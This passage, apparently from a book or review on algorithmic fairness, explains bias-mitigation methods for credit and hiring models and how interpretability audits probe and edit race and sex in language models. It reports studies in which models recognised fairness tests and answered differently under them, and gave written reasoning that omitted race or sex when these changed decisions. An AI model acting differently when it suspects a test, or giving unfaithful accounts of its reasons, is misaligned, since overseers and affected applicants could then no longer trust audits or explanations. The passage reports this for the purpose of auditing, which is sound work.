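The lender relabels 10 people in group B as creditworthy and 10 in group A as not creditworthy, so each group ends up with 40 people labeled creditworthy. To choose whom to relabel, it first trains an ordinary model on the records. It then relabels the rejected people in group B with the highest scores and the accepted people in group A with the lowest.

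If the officers had wrongly marked down 20 people in group B, massaging would correct at most 10 of those labels and make 10 correct labels in group A wrong. If the officers had judged everyone correctly, all 20 changes would be mistakes. Massaging equalises the records but does not show whether the officers' labels were correct.

Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each record the weight

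P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

This is the share of records that would have group a and label y if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. For positives in group A it is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.80.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Group A, negative | 50 | 1.20 | 60 |
| Group B, positive | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Group B, negative | 70 | 0.86 | 60 |

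For learning algorithms that can't handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and delete others to get the same totals as weighting would give. They can pick the records at random or, in "preferential sampling", start with borderline cases, where they expect prejudice to have made the most difference.

If a model can distinguish the groups, reweighing has much the same effect as setting a different threshold for each group. In group A, positives must outnumber negatives by 3 to 2 to have equal total weight, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.60. In group B, the threshold is about 0.39. A model that doesn't receive the group as an input can only approximate this effect through proxies for the group.

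Reweighing may not reduce the gap in selection rates at all. Suppose the only feature is whether someone has a steady job, and in both groups 80% of recorded positives have one, as do 20% of recorded negatives. Most people with steady jobs are positive with or without the weights, so the model approves them either way. It therefore selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, the same 12-point gap as without reweighing. On the weighted records, however, the same model selects 44% of each group, so a lender that forgot to remove the weights before testing would find no gap.

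The methods did better on real data. In a census sample of 48,842 people, the share with incomes above $50,000 was 19.45 percentage points higher for men than for women. The predictions of an ordinary decision tree, a model that sorts people with a series of questions, had a gap of 16.48 points. Removing sex from the data left the gap at 16.65. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. That loss is modest, but predicting a low income for everybody would already be 76.3% accurate, and the tree lost nearly a fifth of its advantage over that baseline.

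Kamiran and Calders also derived what parity should cost. If a lender keeps its number of approvals fixed and changes randomly chosen decisions, the expected loss of accuracy is

2 × (2 × accuracy − 1) × (A's share of applicants) × (B's share) × reduction in gap

For the lender in the running example, the formula predicts that closing the 18-point gap would lower accuracy by 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 18 = 5.4 points. It assumes that the decisions being changed are as likely to be correct as any others. This lender would have to reverse 9 approvals in group A, where 86% are correct, and 9 refusals in group B, where 90% are correct, so accuracy would fall by about 6.8 points.

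### Differences that legitimate features explain

In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders aim for conditional demographic parity, which allows differences between groups' rates that a legitimate feature explains. Equalising the overall rates ignores such explanations. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary university.

| | Medicine: women | Medicine: men | Computer science: women | Computer science: men |
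|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

The university admits 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 points. Part of the gap arises because more women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into. To measure that part, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate the rate at which each programme would have admitted applicants if there had been no prejudice. They use the average of the programme's rates for men and women, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would admit 24% of women and 36% of men. Choice of programme therefore accounts for 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are discrimination.

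They take that average because they assume that prejudice adds a fixed bonus to men's scores and subtracts the same amount from women's. Using each programme's actual admission rate, 17% and 43%, would explain 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. But medicine's 17% is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university marked down, so this method would count some of the discrimination as explained.

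"Local massaging" relabels applicants within each programme until men and women have the same acceptance rate. Massaging the whole data set at once can overcorrect. In the census data, methods that equalised men's and women's overall rates left women with an advantage over men of the same marital status.

Whether that matters depends on whether marital status justifies a pay gap. A related feature in the same data, relationship, explains even more of the gap, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely records people's sex. Working hours are a more plausible justification, since the men worked 42.4 hours a week on average and the women 36.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of feature to the law or to experts in the field.

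### Representations that hide the group

Another approach replaces people's features with a learned representation, a list of numbers meant to reveal as little as possible about their group. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues represent each person by their probabilities of belonging to each of a few typical profiles. They train the model to make every profile equally common in both groups while keeping the information that predicts the label.

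If the method succeeds, any decision based only on the profiles satisfies demographic parity, even if the decision-maker wants to discriminate. This could suit an organisation that shares data with others. But if the groups' repayment rates really differ, the profiles have to lose some information about who will repay.

### Changing the learning algorithm

Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, modified a simple kind of model. Naive Bayes starts with the odds of a positive label and multiplies them by a factor for each feature, as if the features were independent among people with the same label. Calders and Verwer tried three ways to make its decisions independent of a protected attribute:

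- They changed the model's probability of a positive decision.
- They trained a separate model for each group and balanced the two. To use this version, a lender must know each applicant's group.
- They added a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without bias. The program alternates between estimating these labels and refitting the model to them.

The hidden-variable method is the most ambitious because it is meant to recover the true labels, not just equalise the results. It works only if discrimination changed the labels in the way the model assumes. On the census data, *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) reports a better trade-off between accuracy and parity for its own methods than for a naive Bayes model of this type.

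*Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (2010) changes how decision trees are built. The standard algorithm splits the data at each step using the question that best separates positive from negative labels. The modified algorithm also measures how well each question separates the protected groups, and favors questions that separate the labels but not the groups.

In a small example from Kamiran and colleagues, the tree would avoid sex discrimination by sorting people by ethnicity. Four of the five men and two of the five women have positive labels. Asking about ethnicity separates these labels better than asking about sex does, and it doesn't separate the sexes at all, since three of the men and three of the women are native. They warn that removing one kind of discrimination can introduce another. The new way of choosing questions also did little to reduce discrimination on its own,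 which surprised them.

A more general method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × unfairness

The unfairness term can be the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, or another measure that the program can calculate. With a λ of 0.5, training can add up to half a point of error for each point by which it narrows the gap. Developers usually try several values of λ because they can't know in advance how large a gap each will leave.

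In adversarial training, the penalty comes from a second model, which learns to predict each person's group from the first model's output. The first model learns to predict the label while making the group harder to predict. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, show that the fairness criterion depends on the second model's inputs. If the only input is the first model's prediction, training moves the first model towards demographic parity. If the true label is also an input, the target is equalised odds, because the prediction must then contain no information about the group beyond what the label contains.

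Representations can still contain demographic information that a weak adversary fails to detect. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained a text model until its adversary predicted the writers' demographics no better than chance. They then trained a new classifier on the same representations, and it predicted those demographics substantially better than chance.

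Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the problem into a series of ordinary weighted ones. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train a model on the weighted records.
2. Measure how far it violates the chosen criterion, such as demographic parity or equalised odds.
3. Increase the price of the violations that remain, recalculate the weights, and train again.

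To see where the weights come from, suppose the lender minimises its share of mistakes plus 0.1 × (group A's selection rate − group B's). With 100 people in each group, approving someone in group A adds as much to this total as 0.2 of a mistake, and approving someone in group B subtracts the same amount. Measured in mistakes, approving a recorded positive in group A adds 0.2 and refusing it adds 1, so the record's weight is the difference, 0.8. Approving a recorded negative in group A adds 1.2 and refusing it adds nothing, so its weight is 1.2. In group B, the weights are 1.2 for positives and 0.8 for negatives.

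These are close to the weights from reweighing, which were 0.80, 1.20, 1.33 and 0.86. But reweighing calculates its weights only once, while the reduction keeps adjusting them until the gap on the training data is small enough. The reduction's final output is usually a random mixture of the models it trained, so two identical applicants may get different decisions.

### Changing a finished model

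Threshold adjustment is the best-known way to correct a model after training. For decision trees, Kamiran and colleagues developed an alternative that doesn't use the protected attribute when making decisions. A tree's questions sort people into leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same decision. The method reverses the decisions of some leaves to narrow the gap in favorable decision rates between the protected group and everyone else. It starts with the leaf whose reversal narrows the gap most per point of accuracy lost, and repeats this until the gap is small enough.

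Suppose the lender's detailed scores came from a tree with four leaves that approves people who score 1.0 or 0.5 and refuses those who score 0.3 or 0. Reversing either of the middle leaves would widen the gap in approval rates, because group A has more of the people who score 0.3 and group B has more of those who score 0.5. Of the two remaining leaves, the better one to reverse under the method's rule is the lowest, which means approving the 46 people who score 0, 42 of whom are in group B. None of the 46 would repay. Accuracy would fall by 23 points, and group B's approval rate would go from 18 points below group A's to 20 points above it.

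Real trees have more leaves, so the method can make smaller changes. On the census data, it reduced the gap to zero while keeping accuracy reasonably high. Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando extended the idea to forests, which combine many trees. Bagriacik and Otero (2025) consider fairness when deciding which branches to cut from a finished tree.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Criterion | Needs the group for each decision? | What it assumes about the labels |
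|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging and reweighing | Demographic parity, not guaranteed | No | Groups should have equal shares of positives |
| Local massaging | Conditional demographic parity | No | Same, among people alike in a legitimate feature |
| Separate naive Bayes models | Demographic parity | Yes | Groups should have equal shares of positives |
| Adversarial training and the reduction | Demographic parity or equalised odds | No | For equalised odds, that they are correct |
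| Leaf relabelling | Demographic parity | No | That they are a fair guide to accuracy |
| Threshold adjustment | Demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity | Usually | For the last two, that they are correct |

Every method in the table requires data on people's groups during development, despite the legal risk that d'Alessandro and colleagues describe. Kamiran and colleagues note that changing the data works with any learning algorithm but guarantees nothing about the final model, while changing the algorithm or the finished model gives more control but needs a new method for each type of model.

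### Which methods work best?

Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats the others, so independent comparisons are more informative. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, applied 17 methods to eight decision tasks, using several types of model and several measures of fairness. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced performance in 53%. In 25% of cases they made both worse. Even the most successful method had the best trade-off between fairness and performance in only 30% of cases.

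In their study of census data, Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in earlier comparisons of discrimination-aware methods. Many studies compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could look fairer at a given accuracy only because its model predicted better to begin with. Many also compared methods that left gaps of different sizes between groups.

Their solution, "unprocessing", takes a finished model and finds the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy with no fairness requirement. This undoes the fairness method's effect on the thresholds, so they could compare thousands of underlying models on equal terms. The best results came from training the most accurate model available and adjusting its thresholds afterwards.

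That is strong evidence about equalising error rates on large data sets when decisions can legally use group membership. It is less helpful to a US lender that is barred from using race in its decisions, or to anyone with biased labels, because Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy and error rates against recorded labels. Results also depend on which fairness measure a study reports, as Elzayn and Goldin's tests showed.

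Many of the differences between methods may be noise. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler et al., 2019) varied the split of the same data into training and test sets and found that the results were sensitive to it. This sensitivity is expected when groups are small. If a test set contains 100 repayers from each of two groups and the model approves 80% of both in the long run, the measured true positive rates will still differ by 6 points or more about three times in ten.

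Individual decisions can be unstable too. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained many models on random resamples of the same data. For some people, the models disagreed so much that the decision was effectively arbitrary. When the researchers combined the models and made no decision in those cases, most of the standard data sets showed only small gaps between groups, even without a fairness method. Researchers who test one model on one split could easily credit a method with closing a gap that wasn't really there.

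### Who loses when the gap closes

Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down in standard toolkits. It can begin in the data, as when massaging marked 10 creditworthy people in group A as uncreditworthy.

The lender that knows only who has a steady job is an extreme case. It approves 50 people in group A and 38 in group B. Any rule that favours people with steady jobs will favour group A, so the lender can reach exact parity only by ignoring jobs and giving everyone the same chance of a loan. Refusing everyone makes 80 recorded mistakes and approving everyone makes 120, so a method that minimises mistakes subject to parity, like the reduction, would refuse everyone. All 88 borrowers would lose their loans, including the 38 in group B, which parity was supposed to help.

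The same thing happens in real results, though the effect is milder. Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training to equalise error rates between men and women in the census data, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. Without adversarial training, the model missed 37% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women. With it, the model missed 43% of the men and still about 45% of the women. The gap nearly closed, almost entirely because the model got worse at recognising high-earning men.

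Sometimes accuracy falls for the worse-off group as well. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing fairness methods for image models reduced accuracy in every group, especially in those where the models had been most accurate. Large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly, so there may be no gap between groups in the training data for a fairness penalty to reduce, and the unfairness appears only with new images. Of the methods they tested, only their own improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups. It generates additional training images instead of restricting how the model uses existing ones.

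## What an interpretability audit should look for under each definition

An interpretability audit looks for discrimination by examining how a model reaches its outputs, including its internal representations. Researchers can now find a direction inside a language model that represents applicants' race, and amplify it or edit it out. Whether that direction counts as evidence of discrimination depends on the definition. The lender in the running example approves 56 applicants from group A and 38 from group B, which violates demographic parity regardless of how its model works internally. Its error rates are equal across the groups, so it satisfies equalised odds even if the model represents every applicant's group.

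### The evidence each definition calls for

| Definition or problem | What the auditor has to find out | Evidence needed | What the model's internals add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Does group membership, or a proxy serving as one, change the decision? | Applications that differ only in a signal of the group | Whether the decision depends on a representation of the group |
| Demographic parity | Are selection rates equal? | Decisions and groups | The cause of a gap, but not the verdict |
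| Equalised odds, equal opportunity | Are the relevant error rates equal? | Decisions, groups and trusted labels | The features behind the errors in each group |
| Calibration within groups | Does a score mean the same in each group? | Scores, groups and trusted labels | Features that predict differently in each group |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would the decision differ had the person belonged to another group? | A causal model, and a view on which routes are legitimate | The paths that carry the attribute's effect through the model |
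| Label bias | Does the label record the target? | Independent evidence about the target | Possibly nothing |

Label bias isn't a definition of discrimination, but it can spoil the evidence for equalised odds and calibration.

Internals matter most for disparate treatment. The hard cases involve proxies. A college's name might raise an applicant's score because its graduates tend to repay, or because it tells the model the applicant's race. If the college and the applicant's first name both feed the same internal representation of race, and the decision depends on that representation, the second explanation becomes more likely. (Courts may also ask why a company built or chose the model, which its internals don't record.)

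For equalised odds, an auditor would start with the model's mistakes. When the lender's scores were less informative about group B, it refused 12 of the 30 people in that group who would have repaid. The auditor could look for the features that lowered those 12 scores, and might find empty credit files. For calibration, the auditor would look for features, such as unstable housing, that predict the outcome in one group but not the other. Inspecting the model can also reveal problems that a calibration test misses. The redlining lender's scores passed the test even though its model used only the neighbourhood.

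Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of the world as well as access to the lender's model. Group membership affects income before anyone applies for a loan, so the auditor can trace only the rest of the route, from income to the decision. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the effect of race or sex on a résumé's score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

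The qualifications are education and work experience, and the proxies are name and address. Their effects on scores can cancel out. If women scored 4 points higher than men through qualifications and 4 points lower through names and addresses, the average scores would be equal and a comparison of outcomes would show no gap. Yu and colleagues tested eight models on 60,800 artificial résumés built from US population statistics and found patterns of discrimination that overall gaps had hidden. They accept that others might sort the features into qualifications and proxies differently.

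All of these methods can miss label bias. An auditor who inspected the internals of the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness would have found it using medical records to predict spending, as its designers intended. Biased labels sometimes leave traces inside a model, but finding no traces is weak evidence that the labels are right.

### Swapping names

The simplest test of disparate treatment, changing only the name on an application, needs no access to internals.

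For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

They also found that a simple version of the test reveals very little. The models declared a tie every time they ranked four copies of one application that differed only in the race suggested by the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, though the question didn't suggest that answer. A tie between otherwise identical applications doesn't show how a model would rank real candidates, who differ in quality.

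Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. Only 2% of answers then mentioned a fairness test. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, although the difference between those two effects could be due to chance.

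One of the researchers' own checks nearly misled them because the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants', but the difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

The researchers warn against treating their result as proof of fairness. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported, but they could not do so in lending or triage. They also used only names as signals and kept the prompts short.

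Approval rates can be nearly equal across groups even when changing the name on an application changes some decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with names associated with white Americans and 27.13% of those with names associated with Black Americans. In 12 pairs it approved only the application with the white-associated name, and in 10 only the one with the Black-associated name. An auditor comparing approval rates would find almost no difference, while one checking whether the name changed any decision would find 22 cases. Some of these might reflect a quirk of a particular name rather than race.

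### Attributions, probes and interventions

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is

weight × (applicant's value − baseline value)

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.02 to the score for every $1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns $40,000, income contributes −0.2 if the baseline is $50,000, and zero if it is $40,000. The attribution therefore depends on whom the auditor compares the applicant with. It also can't show whether income matters because it helps people repay or because it is a proxy for race.

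A probe is a small model that an auditor trains to predict an attribute from another model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. If the probe predicts race accurately on new cases, the activations contain information about race, but the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties the task didn't require. In artificial tasks, models even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

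To find out whether a model uses an attribute, an auditor has to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a method that removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's performance on its main task changes. An auditor can also amplify the property, or replace it with the value it would have for someone in another group, and see whether the decision changes.

Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between the mortgage model's activations for Black and white names. The difference grew through most of the model's 48 layers and almost disappeared in the last. When they added 40 times this difference to the activations in the middle layers, the model refused nearly all of 32 applications with white names that it had previously approved. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for refused applications with Black names had little effect. In the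 model Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about applications with Black names were easier to flip than those about applications with white names.

The paper concludes that auditing outputs is not enough. Its experiment shows that the model can respond to race when someone amplifies the signal, although its approval rates were almost equal across races in ordinary use. The natural difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 is a drastic change. A control test with pairs of names from the same race flipped far fewer decisions, but the comparison isn't quite even because those differences were smaller and so changed the activations less.

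### When removing the attribute makes things worse

A small linear model shows how a model can represent group membership without using it, and what can go wrong when someone removes that representation. It adapts an example from Hardt and colleagues, using the running example's base rates of 60% and 30%.

Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, w, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−2w)) in both groups. Among people who would repay, wealth averages 1.20 in group A and 0.58 in group B. Among those who would default, it averages −0.80 and −1.42. Within each of these four sets of people, wealth follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The lender's model computes wealth and group membership internally and combines them as

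score = w + c × b

where b is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The lender approves anyone with a score above 0.

If c is zero, a probe can read b perfectly from the model's internals, yet changing b never changes a decision. Even if b were deleted, a probe could still predict the group correctly about two times in three from wealth alone, because group A is richer.

Now suppose c is 0.63, which exactly offsets the difference in wealth between people with the same outcome. The table shows what happens when an auditor has this term removed.

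| Group A / group B | With the group term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 89% / 89% | 89% / 72% |
| False positive rate | 21% / 21% | 21% / 8% |
| Selection rate | 62% / 41% | 62% / 27% |
| Chance of repaying at a score of 0 | 50% / 22% | 50% / 50% |

Removing the term stops the model from using group membership directly and makes a score mean the same in both groups. But it also violates equalised odds and widens the gap in selection rates from 20 points to 35. An auditor looking for disparate treatment would therefore object to keeping the term, while one checking equal opportunity would object to removing it.

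Experiments on real text models also show that erasing too much information about an attribute can worsen both accuracy and the gap in selection rates. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports tests in which a model classified the sentiment of texts after a procedure had erased information about race. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, erasing race until a classifier could recover it only 55% of the time cut the gap from 11 points to 2, and accuracy fell by less than a point. When the two were strongly linked, the same degree of erasure cut the gap from 38 points to 7, but accuracy fell from 72% to 58%. Stopping earlier, when a classifier could still recover race 65% of the time, left a smaller gap of 2 points and a higher accuracy of 64%.

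*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) explains part of the difficulty. If a model encodes an attribute in a complicated way, erasing it thoroughly often means neutralising much of the representation, including parts the task needs.

### Editing race and sex in hiring models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They changed only the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés to suggest Black or white men or women. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and two sizes of Gemma-3.

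The study ran every test with four different instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. Some prompts also named a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and described its culture using text from its careers page. Others told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

With the simplest prompts, the instructions kept gaps in interview rates close to zero. The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks added the description of Meta. Mistral's gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 percentage points to 11, and the commercial models' gaps were between 6 and 9 points. In each case the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gap between women and men was usually smaller. Deleting the company's language about diversity made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason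 before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also required them to be highly selective.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations:

1. They ran short artificial scenarios about people from each group through the model and averaged the activations at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and rescaled the result to get a direction, u, for race. They did the same for sex.
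3. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model processed a résumé, they moved every activation, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit sets every activation to 2 along that direction. After the edit, all the gaps were below 2.5 points, and most were below 1.

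The edit also worked on a proxy for race. When given no names, the models had favoured applicants who belonged to alumni groups of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over members of the equivalent groups at Georgetown or Emory. Neutralising the race direction removed most of this preference, even though the direction came from a different set of texts that didn't involve these colleges. This is fairly good evidence that the models had treated the college as a sign of race.

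The table shows two side effects: changes in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and in how many applicants the models accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before / after | Accepted before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
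| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't explain all of the changes in acceptance, although Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to that. An edit that closes a gap by bringing one group to the other's rate moves overall acceptance by half the gap, which would be about 6 points for the largest average gap they report. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must have changed that model's decisions about applicants in general. Nobody knows whether the additional interviews went to good candidates.

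The study measured the difference in interview rates between identical résumés with different names, which is evidence about disparate treatment. Because both groups had the same résumés, it also measured demographic parity, but only in that artificial pool. Real groups of applicants have different résumés, so a model that treats names identically could still select the groups at different rates. If the model had favoured the group with weaker résumés, an edit that removed this preference would widen the gap in selection rates.

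The study didn't test equalised odds or calibration because it had no record of who would have done the job well. It also didn't test counterfactual fairness in the full sense, because changing the name on a fixed résumé leaves out any effect of race on the person's education and career.

These results are compatible with those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no bias in newer models. They used short prompts, and the older models had also seemed unbiased with short prompts. It is unclear whether the newer models would still seem unbiased if the prompt included a page about company culture.

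### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant can't tell from a gap between groups whether the decision on their own application would have been different. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each applicant twice with the same model, the second time with the protected attributes and close proxies set to the advantaged group's values. The difference between the two scores is called the shift.

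Barach tried this on a simple model trained on census data, treating a high income as the favourable decision. One person scored 28.1 and failed, but would have scored 66.3 and passed with the attributes changed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people who had lost a favourable decision because of those attributes, while reviewing members of disadvantaged groups first found only 6%.

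Barach also ranked decisions by the share of their total attribution that came from protected attributes. This plausible alternative scored 0.265 at identifying changed decisions, compared with 0.963 for the size of the shift, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did badly because attribution doesn't account for the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, losing 0.05 changes the decision for an applicant who would otherwise score 0.52, but losing 0.20 doesn't change it for one who would otherwise score 0.30.

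Barach defined a changed decision using the same two scores, so anyone who has both can identify every such decision exactly. This makes the 0.963 less impressive. The test doesn't show that the method finds discrimination through proxies nobody thought to change.

When Barach tried to correct the flagged decisions, women's selection rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the four-fifths threshold. Education and working hours, which Barach counted as merit, also differ between the sexes. An auditor concerned only with direct use of sex could accept the remaining gap, but one who requires demographic parity could not.

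### Explanations that leave out the cause

Auditors can't rely on the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, because it may not mention race or sex even when these affect the decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of commercial models in the settings where they had found bias, and it never mentioned either one. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns, and again found no mention in its reasoning.

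In one example, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because of her long experience and leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing his government and military background and the résumé's format. Its reasoning about Williams had listed the same two weaknesses but treated them as minor.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. Their program works in four steps:

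1. A language model looks at 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions.
2. For each factor, the program writes versions of many applications with and without it.
3. It counts how many decisions change in each direction and tests whether the imbalance could be due to chance.
4. It keeps the factors that the tested model cites as a reason in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

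The program tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an application mentioned a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, several models favoured women or Black applicants by 3 to 5 points. The program also found factors that earlier researchers hadn't looked for, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

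Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. A preference for Spanish speakers would count, for example, even though Spanish may be a real qualification for some jobs. Their method also discards factors that the models openly cite. A lender that admitted to refusing people because of their religion would therefore pass this test, so a clean result doesn't rule out disparate treatment.

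Searching a model's internals can also miss the cause. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can try to interpret, and found no feature that represented race. Yet adding the race difference to the same model's activations had reversed its decisions. They suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. Some newer methods train a second language model to describe activations in words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the users of these methods so far are mostly expert auditors, and the hiring audit it sketches is still speculative.

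### Missing labels and missing groups

Auditors outside a company often can't see its model's internals and may have to pay for every query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of queries needed to compare how well a model ranks people in two groups. The method trains two stand-in models that both fit the answers received so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close.

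This method took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02 on a deliberately biased comment filter, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. It took 340 queries instead of 1,748 on GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Equal ranking accuracy is a weaker condition than equalised odds. The redlining lender's ranking accuracy was almost equal across groups, even though its true positive rates were very unequal. Hartmann and colleagues also assume that the auditor already has correct labels and knows everyone's group. More queries won't reveal whether the people a lender refused would have repaid.

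Data on group membership are often missing as well. Yu and colleagues made artificial résumés partly because real collections usually leave out applicants' race and sex for privacy reasons. Auditors can guess the groups from names or addresses, but wrong guesses affect the results. If an auditor put a random 10 of each group's 100 applicants in the other group, the selection rates of the lender in the running example would appear to be about 54% and 40%, a gap of 14 points instead of 18.

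*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) identifies conditions under which adjusting decisions to equalise error rates still reduces bias when the recorded groups are partly wrong. But an auditor needs some knowledge of how the errors arose to check whether those conditions hold, and may not have it if the faulty records are the only ones available.
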